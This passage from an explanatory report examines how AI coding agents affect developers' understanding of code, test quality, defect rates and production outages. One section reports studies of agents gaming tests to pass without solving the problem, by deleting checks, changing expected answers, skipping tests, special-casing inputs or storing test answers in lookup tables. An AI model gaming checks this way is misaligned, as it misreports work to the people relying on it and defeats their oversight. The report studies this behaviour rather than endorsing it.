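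All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete programs. When the researchers adjusted for this, the agent users did worse. A good first version had partly made up for weaker understanding, and cognitive debt could go unnoticed at work in the same way.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) used a task closer to code review. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read only the task description for a third. The researchers then planted faults in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants, without advance warning, to find them.

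| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching | Estimated time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The unseen code contained five faults and the other programs four, so the comparison with it is approximate.

AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to the later search, so a developer would have to search the code about 20 times to lose the time saved. But participants also missed more faults in the AI-assisted code, and one missed fault in a real system could take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

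People who had worked with the assistant still knew the code much better than people who had never seen it. This is somewhat reassuring about developers who direct an assistant closely. But a developer who hands a whole task to an autonomous agent may know the resulting code little better than an outsider does, and then neither the developer nor the reviewer knows it as an author would.

### How far the trials apply to experienced teams

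A short task with an unfamiliar library is more like adopting a new tool or joining a new team than like changing a system that the same people have maintained for years, because those people can fit new code into what they already know. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work that uses existing skills but make it harder to learn new ones.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience, so general programming experience did not obviously protect AI users from scoring lower. The paper's figures show that more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The participants were new to the library, though, and the trial did not test experienced maintainers of a system.

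The trial also left out much of what a well-run team does to build understanding. Participants worked alone, as fast as they could, on code they would never see again, and took the quiz immediately afterwards. On a real team, they would discuss the design, answer reviewers' questions and return to the code later. These habits might close the gap, but the team might have less time for them as output grows.

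Oertel and colleagues summarise two small studies with mixed results. Qiao and colleagues found that 15 people using GitHub Copilot in an existing codebase performed better on the tasks but understood the codebase no better, although those who checked the AI's work often understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI, but those who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned.

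Anecdotes suggest experts can lose track of their own work too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### What developers report

Companies with products to sell sponsored several surveys on this subject. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted one for Undo, which offers AI-powered tools for finding the causes of software failures. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the survey found that agents had sped up coding but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. The finding is plausible, but it describes the problem that Undo's product addresses.

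A survey of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners by the software company Flux found that 35% of teams use AI to write code but don't release it because they aren't confident they can do so safely. LeadDev attributes this to teams being unable to see clearly what the AI has produced. Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?* reports that Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Sonar's figure measures trust rather than understanding, and a developer may distrust a change because they understand it well.

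Academic surveys have asked more directly what reviewers need. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they judge pull requests by people and by AI. Respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-authored change when they remained uncertain, and that they valued a clear statement of who owned it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 36% of developers thought it would help to give reviewers the author's intent, and 18% suggested telling reviewers how the author made the change and how well the author understands it.

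In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, higher ratings of one's own understanding went with faster fault-finding. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings scored their understanding of hand-written and AI-assisted code equally, although participants did worse on the AI-assisted code on average. A survey that asks people how well they understand their code could therefore miss a real loss of understanding.

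### The reply that nobody ever understood everything

Storey acknowledges that no one on a large team has ever understood the whole system, and that developers have always used libraries and copied solutions they did not fully understand. But she is concerned that AI makes these gaps in understanding grow faster and harder to notice.

The strength of the reply depends on how debt is defined. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person genuinely understands, so a team can go further into debt by adding code that nobody will ever need to change. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what a team understands with what its work requires it to understand.

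The definition allows people to specialise. If ten engineers each know a different tenth of the system, the team may still have all the knowledge it needs. The team lacks that knowledge when the only person who knows the payment code leaves, or when an agent rewrites that code and nobody learns the new version.

Tavantzis, Storey and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. These describe cognitive debt building up while code works and passes its tests, then making maintenance and debugging harder. Because the researchers searched for discussions of lost understanding, their review can show how people experience the problem but not how common it is.

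A second reply, from Monperrus, is that agents can explain code on request. If an engineer asks what depends on the order of the shop's discounts, an agent might find the refund code within seconds. If its answers are reliably correct, engineers may not need to remember such details. But an agent can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, and it might invent a plausible one. Storey also warns that AI-written documentation can make a team appear to understand a system that it doesn't understand.

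People may also accept a wrong explanation. LeadDev describes a class in which a teacher named Kästner asked students to fix a security weakness in an AI agent. The coding assistant proposed a fix that sounded robust but did not work, and about 80% of the students lost marks because they believed it. Experienced engineers might have been more sceptical, but they too would have had to understand the problem to see that the explanation was wrong.

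### Testing understanding directly

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes an oral examination for teams at the companies building the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The team could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Every important aspect of the design, implementation and process would need an adequate explanation from at least one person. If the team failed, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until the team had filled the gap in its understanding. A failure would not count against anyone in a performance review.

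The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

It takes 17 audits to have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. An ordinary software company could keep the cost down by auditing only code where a mistake would do serious harm.

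An audit shows whether people can explain their code without help, but the dispute is over whether this matters when they have AI to help them. A company could test this by taking changes written mostly by agents and randomly choosing half for a walkthrough, in which the author explains the change to colleagues without AI. Some months later, other team members would use their normal AI tools to predict the effects of proposed edits and repair planted faults in a copy of the system. If they did better on the code covered by walkthroughs, by enough to justify the time the walkthroughs took, human understanding would still be worth the effort. If they did equally well on both, the case for looking up explanations when needed would be much stronger.

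Such a test would have to be fairly large. Shen and Tamkin found a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size, with each developer tested once, the test would need about 115 developers in each group. Few teams are that big, so several teams or companies would have to take part. If the researchers also recorded how strict each team's review was beforehand, they could check whether good practice protects understanding, as the amplification position predicts.

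## Whether tests still catch mistakes

When the people responsible for a change don't fully understand it, tests may still reveal its faults. But a passing test is evidence of correct code only if the test would have failed on incorrect code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one practitioner's rule that a new test "should fail if you revert the implementation." Teams should follow that rule, but a test can satisfy it and still pass on faulty code.

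### A test can repeat the code's mistake

Suppose the online shop asks an agent for a function that takes off a percentage discount, then a fixed one, and never lets the price fall below zero. The agent writes:

```
def final_price(price, percent, fixed):
    return price * (1 - percent / 100) - fixed
```

The function correctly returns $70 for a $100 order with discounts of 10% and $20, but it returns −$6.50 for a $15 order with the same discounts because the agent didn't set a lower limit.

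The agent then writes a test for the $15 order. If it gets the expected answer by running or reading its own function, the test checks for −6.50 and passes. If it derives the answer from the requirement, the test checks for 0 and fails, which exposes the fault. Testers call the source of the expected answer the oracle.

The faulty test does well on the usual measures. It runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100%. It fails if someone removes the function, as the practitioner's rule requires. It also does well in mutation testing, which plants small faults to see whether tests fail. If a program changes the minus sign before "fixed" to a plus, the function returns 33.50 and the test fails. But mutation testing measures how well tests detect changes to the code's present behaviour, which here is wrong. If a developer later adds the missing limit, the test will fail and make the correction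 look like a new fault.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which the tests' fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models generated them from faulty code. Generating tests from the requirement helps. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five models write checks for ten real bugs, and the checks agreed with the business requirement more than with the existing code, though ten bugs is a small sample. A written requirement also doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the models had a description of the correct behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

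### Why coverage can rise while fault detection does not

An agent told to raise coverage can do so by writing tests that check almost nothing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness when the number of tests is held constant.

More tests don't necessarily catch more mistakes. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared novices who used general AI assistants with novices whose tool only recommended what to test. On one exercise, the novices with general assistants submitted an average of 28.3 tests, compared with 12.0 for the other group. The extra tests brought no statistically significant gain in coverage or fault detection.

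Agents also tend to test simple functions and avoid complex logic, even when developers tell them to maximise coverage, according to *SCATE* (2026). *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) found that tests missed 81% of the Python lines that agents had added inside error-handling blocks, which run only when something goes wrong. Harding's complaint about code that hides errors also concerns error handling. The coverage study did not compare agents with people, who may neglect error handling too.

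Mocks, which stand in for real components, can also make coverage misleading. To test the shop's checkout without charging anyone, a developer might replace the payment service with a mock that accepts every amount. The test runs the line that contacts the payment service, so that line counts as covered, but the test doesn't show that the real service would accept the request. If the real service rejects negative amounts, the checkout can pass its test and fail for customers.

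### How often agents include tests, and what kind they write

Agents included tests more often as 2025 went on. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, studied about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or edited a test file rose from 31% in January to 52% in July. OpenAI's Codex accounts for much of the rise. Its rate rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, when it produced about 70% of the pull requests. Over the same months, the combined rate for the other agents rose only from about 33% to 38%.

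A pull request can include tests that don't test the change. Dipongkor and colleagues studied Python pull requests from the same collection in which agents had changed both code and tests. The agents' tests raised coverage of the changed lines in only 22.5% of these pull requests. In most of the others, the agents added new tests that ran different code.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) used more recent data to compare agents with people. It covered 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026, about 18,000 of which showed traces of an agent. Overall, 60.1% of pull requests with such traces and 59.4% of the others changed test code. But agents were more common in projects that tested less. For changes of the same size in a typical project, the estimates were 55.0% for pull requests with traces of an agent and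 45.8% for the others.

The gap was smallest, at a median of 2.7 points, in the third of projects that already tested the most. A team that requires tests with every change should therefore expect little improvement here. The Java projects were mostly small, with a median of three people opening pull requests, so the results may not apply to large teams. GitClear also found that heavy users of AI write more test code.

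In comparable changes, agents also added tests in about 7 to 10 more of every 100 pull requests than people did, modified existing tests in about 5 to 8 fewer, and deleted tests less often. Someone can write a new test without knowing the old ones, but has to know what an old test is for before changing or deleting it. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents were worst at updating tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour. For example, if the shop starts to allow three discount codes on an order, a test with two codes still passes, so an agent that looks only for failures has no reason to add a third code to it.

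Agents' new tests were similar to people's. Among tests that contained assertions (statements that check a result), agents' averaged 2.39 assertions per test and people's averaged 2.36. About 6.4% of agents' new tests and 10.6% of people's had no explicit check, although people more often put checks in shared helper functions, which weren't counted. Milanese and colleagues also found no difference in how well tests covered the changed code in the 95 projects where they could measure it. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that checks were less clear in AI-written tests, with 11.58% of assertions classed as ambiguous or unclassifiable, against 1.46% in human-written ones. However, it also found that agents tested a wider variety of edge cases.

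The evidence on whether agents overuse mocks is mixed. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for other developers. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in mock use between agents' and other developers' Java tests of the same length. The studies cover different languages and count mocks differently, so they can't establish whether agents had stopped overusing mocks by 2026. A high count also doesn't prove overuse, since some components, such as a payment service, are impractical to use in every test.

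### Whether agents' tests catch planted and real faults

In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker*, Leith (2026) directly measured how well AI-written tests detect faults. The tests came from Extractor, a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked it to. Leith compared Claude's tests with those of Django and Pandas, two widely used projects with mostly human-written tests. Both projects have been developed for more than a decade, so they set a demanding standard.

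| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when Leith undoes the code change they came with | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Planted faults caught in the code changed along with the test | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults caught anywhere in the code the test is estimated to run | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
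| Tests with a moderate design flaw | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

Claude's tests caught about as many faults as people's tests did but had somewhat more design flaws. One test was meant to check that an exact match for a name takes priority over a partial match. Its data contained only one item, so both kinds of match gave the same answer, and the test still passed when Leith disabled exact matching.

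Leith examined AI-written tests in two large open-source projects, Quay and AWX. The tests caught 44.8% of planted faults in Quay and 58.8% in AWX, close to or better than the rates for human-written tests. Earlier studies reported worse results for AI-written tests, but they mostly used older models and generated each test in isolation.

These measures assume that the code was correct when the test was written. The faulty discount test would pass them, because it fails when someone removes the function and it catches planted errors. A test added with a new function fails when that function is removed, however weak its check. Leith's results are therefore good evidence that recent agents can write tests that protect existing behaviour, but much weaker evidence that those tests would reveal a misunderstood requirement.

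### When agents make tests pass without fixing the code

An agent can get past a failing test without solving the problem. It might weaken the test by deleting a check, changing the expected answer or marking the test to be skipped. It might also write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues both forms.

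The incentive to cheat is greatest when no honest solution exists. Suppose the shop's requirement now clearly states the lower limit, but the old test still passes only if the result is −6.50. An agent cannot honestly satisfy the requirement and pass every test. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such conflicts, so a model can pass only by cheating. The leading models of the time frequently did, and stronger models generally cheated more. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial agents all gamed tests on some problems, and did so far more often when the problem was ambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, though, the rate fell over time.

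Telling agents not to cheat on tests doesn't reliably prevent it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Every set of instructions told the agents not to change tests or special-case their inputs, but cheating could emerge and spread among agents working in groups. *SpecBench* (2026) checks for special-casing on long tasks by comparing an agent's results on tests it can see and tests it can't. Some agents stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of building the program.

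Agents behaved better on more ordinary tasks in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment from November. Across 504 steps by four coding agents, a screen found no added instruction to skip a test and no case where the agent's version passed its own tests but failed the original ones. If the steps were independent, zero cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The screen also couldn't detect code that special-cased the original tests, because that code would pass them.

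Milanese and colleagues studied merged Java changes and found that 0.79% of the existing tests that agents modified lost their last explicit check, compared with 0.49% of those that people modified. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have been harmless because the checks were moved into helper functions. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

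Cheating rates on impossible tasks don't predict how often agents will cheat at work, where most tasks have an honest solution. But real test suites do contain wrong and outdated tests. A team can reduce the risk of cheating by letting an agent stop and report a test that seems to contradict the task.

### Whether writing tests first improves agents' results

In test-driven development, a developer writes a test, watches it fail, and then writes code until it passes. The test can't copy its expected answer from code that doesn't exist yet, and the first failure proves that the test can fail. But an agent that misreads the task can put the same mistake in both the test and the code. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes where a test comes from and what gives its expected answer authority. In the shop, an agent could write the test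 as long as the expected answer of zero came from the requirement.

Some trials favour writing tests before code. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) gave two coding agents 20 web-application tasks, and every test-first arrangement scored higher on average than the same agent working normally. The arrangements also organised the agents' work and gave them feedback from tests, so writing the tests first may not explain the gain. With a different model, Qwen3.5, incorrect test results led the agent to make unnecessary repairs and run out of attempts before it reached the real faults.

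In *TDAD* (2026), telling an agent to work test-first made matters worse. These results, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* reports them, come from 100 tasks with a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Instructions to the agent | Tasks solved | Existing tests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 6.08% |
| Work test-first | 31% | 9.94% |
| Work test-first, with a map of the tests a change might affect | 29% | 1.82% |

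The map appears to have helped the agent avoid breaking existing features, though the agent didn't solve more tasks with it. This benefit is uncertain because one bad change can break hundreds of tests, and the share of changes that broke anything did not fall in the same way. The experiment also did not show whether stronger models would respond differently.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, used stronger models to study whether writing new tests helps. They ran four models on the same 500 real software problems, once with standard instructions and once with instructions that encouraged or discouraged new test files. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of problems under standard instructions and on nearly all of them when encouraged, but solved 359 problems both times. Two models that usually wrote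 tests solved 13 and 9 fewer problems when discouraged from doing so, and read 49% and 33% fewer tokens. None of the differences in problems solved was statistically significant, though the results don't rule out a loss of several percentage points.

The effect may have been small partly because many of the files contained more statements that printed a value for the agent to inspect than assertions that would fail on a wrong answer. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests, even when told not to write new ones. The benchmark ended when the agent submitted its solution, so it couldn't measure whether a new test would have caught someone else's mistake a year later, which is a large part of why teams keep tests.

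Together, these studies don't establish that writing tests first improves agents' work. A better trial would give the same model the same budget on every task, randomly vary whether it writes tests before or after the code, and separately vary whether a person supplies the expected answers. It would score the results on hidden tests and on later changes to the same code.

### Which test habits to guard and which have become cheaper

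Agents have made it much less work to write tests, try unusual inputs and fill old gaps in a test suite. They can also help check the tests. Leith had AI agents look for defects in the 42 Extractor tests that caught the fewest planted faults. Five were defective, while the same search found no defects in the 25 tests that caught the most. A team could run mutation testing regularly and have a person read only the tests that catch the fewest faults.

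A person still needs to check the expected answers. For the discount function, someone who knows the requirement only has to confirm that a $15 order with those discounts costs nothing. That takes seconds if the test is short, but AI-written tests are often long. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests averaged 31.0 lines and human-written tests 9.6, with nearly the same coverage. Teams can ask agents for shorter tests and have people write the expected answers for the most important rules before coding begins.

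Edits to existing tests deserve a closer look than new tests, because they can remove protection the team already had. An automated check could flag any pull request that deletes an assertion or changes an expected result, and a reviewer could then check whether the requirement changed too. Someone also has to update or remove tests that no longer match the requirements, which agents do less often than people. For components it usually mocks, the team needs at least a few tests that use the real component or a realistic test version, including tests of what happens when the component refuses a request.

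## Whether more defects reach users

Much of the evidence people quote about AI and defects concerns faults in draft code, which reviewers or tests may still catch before release.

The number of faults in a team's drafts isn't enough to tell how many reach users, because that also depends on the share that review and tests catch. Suppose the drafts contain 100 faults a month and review and tests catch 90, so ten reach users. If AI raises the number in drafts to 170 and the team still catches 90%, 17 reach users. If better tests also raise the share caught to 95%, only eight or nine do.

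### Faults that teams can still catch

One of the most quoted figures comes from CodeRabbit, the AI code review vendor mentioned earlier. In 2025 it ran its own reviewer on 470 open-source pull requests and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in those that AI had helped write. Some of these issues may be false alarms or matters of style, and developers can fix the real ones before merging. The count is per pull request, so larger changes would raise it even if each line were just as good.

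An early trial by GitHub, which sells Copilot, also tested drafts and gave a more favourable result. GitHub randomly assigned 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience to use Copilot or no AI. Everyone wrote part of a web server for restaurant reviews. Among the 202 who submitted valid code, those with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests. Other participants then reviewed the code without knowing who had used Copilot. They found an average of 4.63 "code errors" per submission with Copilot and 5.35 without. However, GitHub counted only faults that made code harder to read, such as unclear names, and not faults that made it work incorrectly.

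The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped people finish a small, well-specified program. Participants did not have to fit the code into an existing system, and no customers used it. The results exclude the 41 people without valid submissions, and this exclusion could favour either group.

Faults that automated checks catch after a merge have come closer to reaching users than those caught before it. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. It appeared in the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells a service for running such checks. The share of runs that succeeded on teams' main codebases had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. Teams seem to have adapted to some of the problems that AI-written code caused at the start of the year. But a failed run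 usually stops a fault before release, so these figures don't measure how many faults reached users.

### How better code can go with less stable releases

DORA's 2025 survey found that people with higher AI adoption reported more throughput, better code quality and more instability. In 2024, DORA had associated every 25% increase in AI adoption with an estimated 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, teams seemed to have learned how to release more with AI, but not how to avoid the added instability.

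The three results are compatible because they describe different things. Code quality is the respondent's opinion of the code behind the main application they work on, while instability concerns what happens when the team deploys it. Suppose a team deploys 100 times a month, with ten changes in each deployment, and each change has a 0.5% chance of causing a failure. AI then improves the code, so that the chance falls to 0.4%. The team now deploys 120 times a month, with 15 changes in each deployment. The share of deployments that fail is

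before: 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

after: 1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Each change is safer and the team delivers more, but a larger share of its deployments fail, and failures rise from about five a month to seven. If the team had kept to ten changes per deployment, its failure rate would have fallen to 3.9%. It would still have had about seven failures a month, because it was releasing 80% more changes, but each failure would have been easier to trace.

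DORA's staff suggest other reasons. They think AI mainly helps individual developers, while stability depends on how the whole organisation tests and releases software. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he expected throughput to improve first because "there's always pressure to move faster". Baolin and Harvey write in *Balancing AI tensions* that developers often use the time they save writing code to audit and verify it, which may help explain why throughput and instability rise together.

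Respondents may also overrate the code. DORA's measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. Someone who trusts AI-generated code will probably rate an application with a lot of it more highly, so some of the link between adoption and quality may come from this measure. When DORA asked directly, 59% of respondents said AI had improved their code quality and 10% said it had made it worse.

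DORA looked for signs that instability does less harm where AI adoption is higher and found none. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. These findings don't support accepting more failures, as some teams might, because AI helps repair the damage quickly.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) doesn't change the finding. It is a guide to calculating whether AI tools pay for themselves, and it builds on the 2025 research, which DORA's website still listed as the latest report in July. In the guide, DORA tells companies to expect a temporary period of lower productivity and instability after they adopt AI. DORA has found higher instability in two annual surveys, so the claim that the instability is temporary remains a forecast.

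InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) describes DORA's sample calculation, in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. DORA assumed this increase and did not measure it. In the example, an organisation with 500 engineers loses $344,000 to the extra downtime, about 3% of the $11.6 million it gains in the first year. This low figure is based on the cost of a typical failure, which is a poor guide to the cost of the worst one.

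### Fewer defects, but more serious ones

*The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot at a large Chinese carmaker, using the company's internal development logs and a difference-in-differences design. It measures both defect density (the number of defects relative to the amount of code) and the severity of each defect.

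| Use of the assistant | Defect density | Severity of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | No significant reduction | Higher |
| Chat | Higher | Higher |
| Code completion | Lower | Higher |

The result for completion may be less worrying than it looks. Suppose a department has 80 minor defects and 20 serious ones. If completion prevents 30 of the minor defects, such as mistyped names, and has no effect on the serious ones, 50 minor and 20 serious defects remain. The serious share rises from 20% to 29%, but only because there are fewer minor defects.

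This can't explain the result for chat, where both defect density and severity were higher. If the amount of code stayed the same, chat use was associated with more serious harm overall. Chat can produce larger blocks of code from a short and perhaps misleading description, which could lead to bigger mistakes. But developers may turn to chat for their hardest problems, where serious defects would be more common anyway.

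Defect density can also stay flat or fall while the total number of defects rises, if a team writes more code. Zhang and colleagues studied one manufacturer and older kinds of assistant. The development logs may include defects that testers caught before they reached customers. The study is mainly useful as a warning that a team can have more serious defects even when its defect count is flat or falling.

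### Where Faros AI and DX disagree

Telemetry, the data that engineering systems record automatically, avoids some of the problems of asking people about their own work. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses it to argue that AI is badly damaging software in production, while DX (2026) reports more mixed results from its own telemetry and surveys. Both companies sell platforms for measuring engineering work, so both benefit if managers worry that they can't see how AI is affecting their teams.

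| | Faros AI | DX |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, over two years | More than 500 organisations, from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Main result on failures | 57.9% more incidents a month and 54% more bugs per developer when AI adoption is high | Failure rates at outlying organisations swing by up to three percentage points either way, against a benchmark of 4% |
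| The company's interpretation | Quality falls everywhere, including in mature organisations | AI has amplified volatility that already existed |

The most alarming figure from Faros AI is a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. The company describes this as a more than threefold rise in the probability of an incident, but *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, its post about the findings, explains that the figure is a ratio, not a probability. One pull request can be linked to several incidents, and some incidents don't come from a pull request.

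The figure also fits poorly with the company's other results. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 ≈ 0.46). Yet Faros AI found that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If team sizes stayed constant, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36).

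The gap may exist because the figures come from different groups of teams, or because of how Faros AI combined them. It calculated a percentage change for each team, which can be enormous if the team started with very few incidents. Suppose one team goes from one incident per 1,000 pull requests to eight, a rise of 700%, while another goes from 20 to 18, a fall of 10%. The average change is a rise of 345%, but the two teams together have only 24% more incidents, 26 instead of 21.

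The average size of a pull request grew by 51.3%, which could account for much of the remaining increase. Incidents per line of changed code may have fallen by about 10% (1.36 ÷ 1.513 ≈ 0.90). This is a rough calculation from averages that may cover different teams, and Faros AI says it still has to examine the effect of size. The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents matters more to customers than the rate per line.

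It is harder to say whether AI caused that rise. Faros AI compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two highest. Adoption generally grew over the period, so this is close to comparing earlier quarters with later ones. The effects of anything else that changed in between, such as layoffs or better incident reporting, would be counted as effects of AI. The company also published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so readers can't tell how many other measures had no such link.

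Chen and Stratton's comparison between firms avoids much of this problem. They found no significant change in bug reports per developer, the same kind of measure that rose by 54% at Faros AI's clients. Their result is stronger evidence about causes, though the two datasets also cover different firms and use different definitions of adoption.

DX's results are easier to reconcile with a moderate increase in failures. About a tenth of Faros AI's clients track deployments, and teams at those clients deployed about 12% less often. Combined with the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents, this implies nearly 80% more incidents per deployment (1.579 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.79). An increase of that size would raise the failure rate from DX's benchmark of 4% to about 7%. That is as far above the benchmark as DX's outliers go, so a change that Faros AI presents as typical would be extreme among DX's clients. The comparison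 is approximate because an incident isn't always a failed deployment.

The companies also differ on whether good practice helps. Faros AI says that organisations with mature practices declined as much as the rest, and presents this as evidence against DORA. But its published changes in bugs and incidents combine all teams, so readers can't compare the declines. Faros AI also argues that surveys miss problems that take months to affect how people feel, a fair criticism of DORA's figures for code quality. But DORA's respondents had already reported instability, one of the problems Faros AI says surveys can't capture.

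DX's wider spread of failure rates fits the amplification position, with some organisations improving and others getting worse. But some of the swings are probably chance, and DX doesn't sort its clients by how good their practices were before AI. DX also reports that developers rate software quality highest in financial services and traditional industries, where output is lowest. Those companies may be trading speed for safety, or their developers may have different standards.

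### Outages at Amazon and the rules that followed

In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or check prices. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon's retail business then called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics, and new uses of AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor.

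The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such rule, that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

An incident can involve AI without involving AI-written code, for example if an engineer follows an assistant's bad advice about a setting. According to the software vendor Tessl, Amazon made a similar distinction when it described earlier disruptions at its cloud business as "user error, not AI error". Tessl also points out that Amazon had laid off around 30,000 corporate employees in two rounds, including many engineers, which could have contributed to the outages.

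By Amazon's account, AI played a part in at least one recent incident, but this doesn't show that AI-assisted changes are riskier than others. According to DX, AI writes more than half of code, so even if that code were as safe as the rest, about half of all outages caused by new code would involve it. Judging its risk would require comparing the share of incidents caused by AI-assisted changes with the share of all comparable changes that were AI-assisted, and Amazon has not published these figures.

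A rule like the reported one also has practical problems. Once most changes involve AI, senior engineers have to approve most of them, and engineers who want to avoid the wait have a reason not to mention using AI. Basing the rule on risk would avoid both problems. Faros AI, for instance, recommends human review for critical, security-sensitive and customer-facing code, and allows AI review for less risky areas. In the online shop, a senior engineer would then approve any change to how customers pay, including one written by hand.

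One of Chen and Stratton's interviewees described a firm that tightened its rules after AI-generated commits caused outages. Firms that react this way limit later damage, so a study of the following months may find no lasting rise in failures. That study would measure the combined effect of AI and the stricter rules.

### When AI finds old defects

AI tools also help people find defects that long predate the tools. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In 2025 he reported that AI-based analysis tools had led to dozens of fixes in code that developers had reviewed and tested for decades. In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude had found 22 security vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

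Both projects have long been carefully reviewed and tested, so these discoveries show how many defects can survive good human practice. They also weaken the assumption that AI can only add defects to a well-run project. But they don't show that AI writes safer code, because AI was only searching for defects, and experienced maintainers confirmed each finding. Searching with AI can also waste maintainers' time. Curl ended its payments for vulnerability reports in early 2026 after people sent in many worthless AI-written ones.

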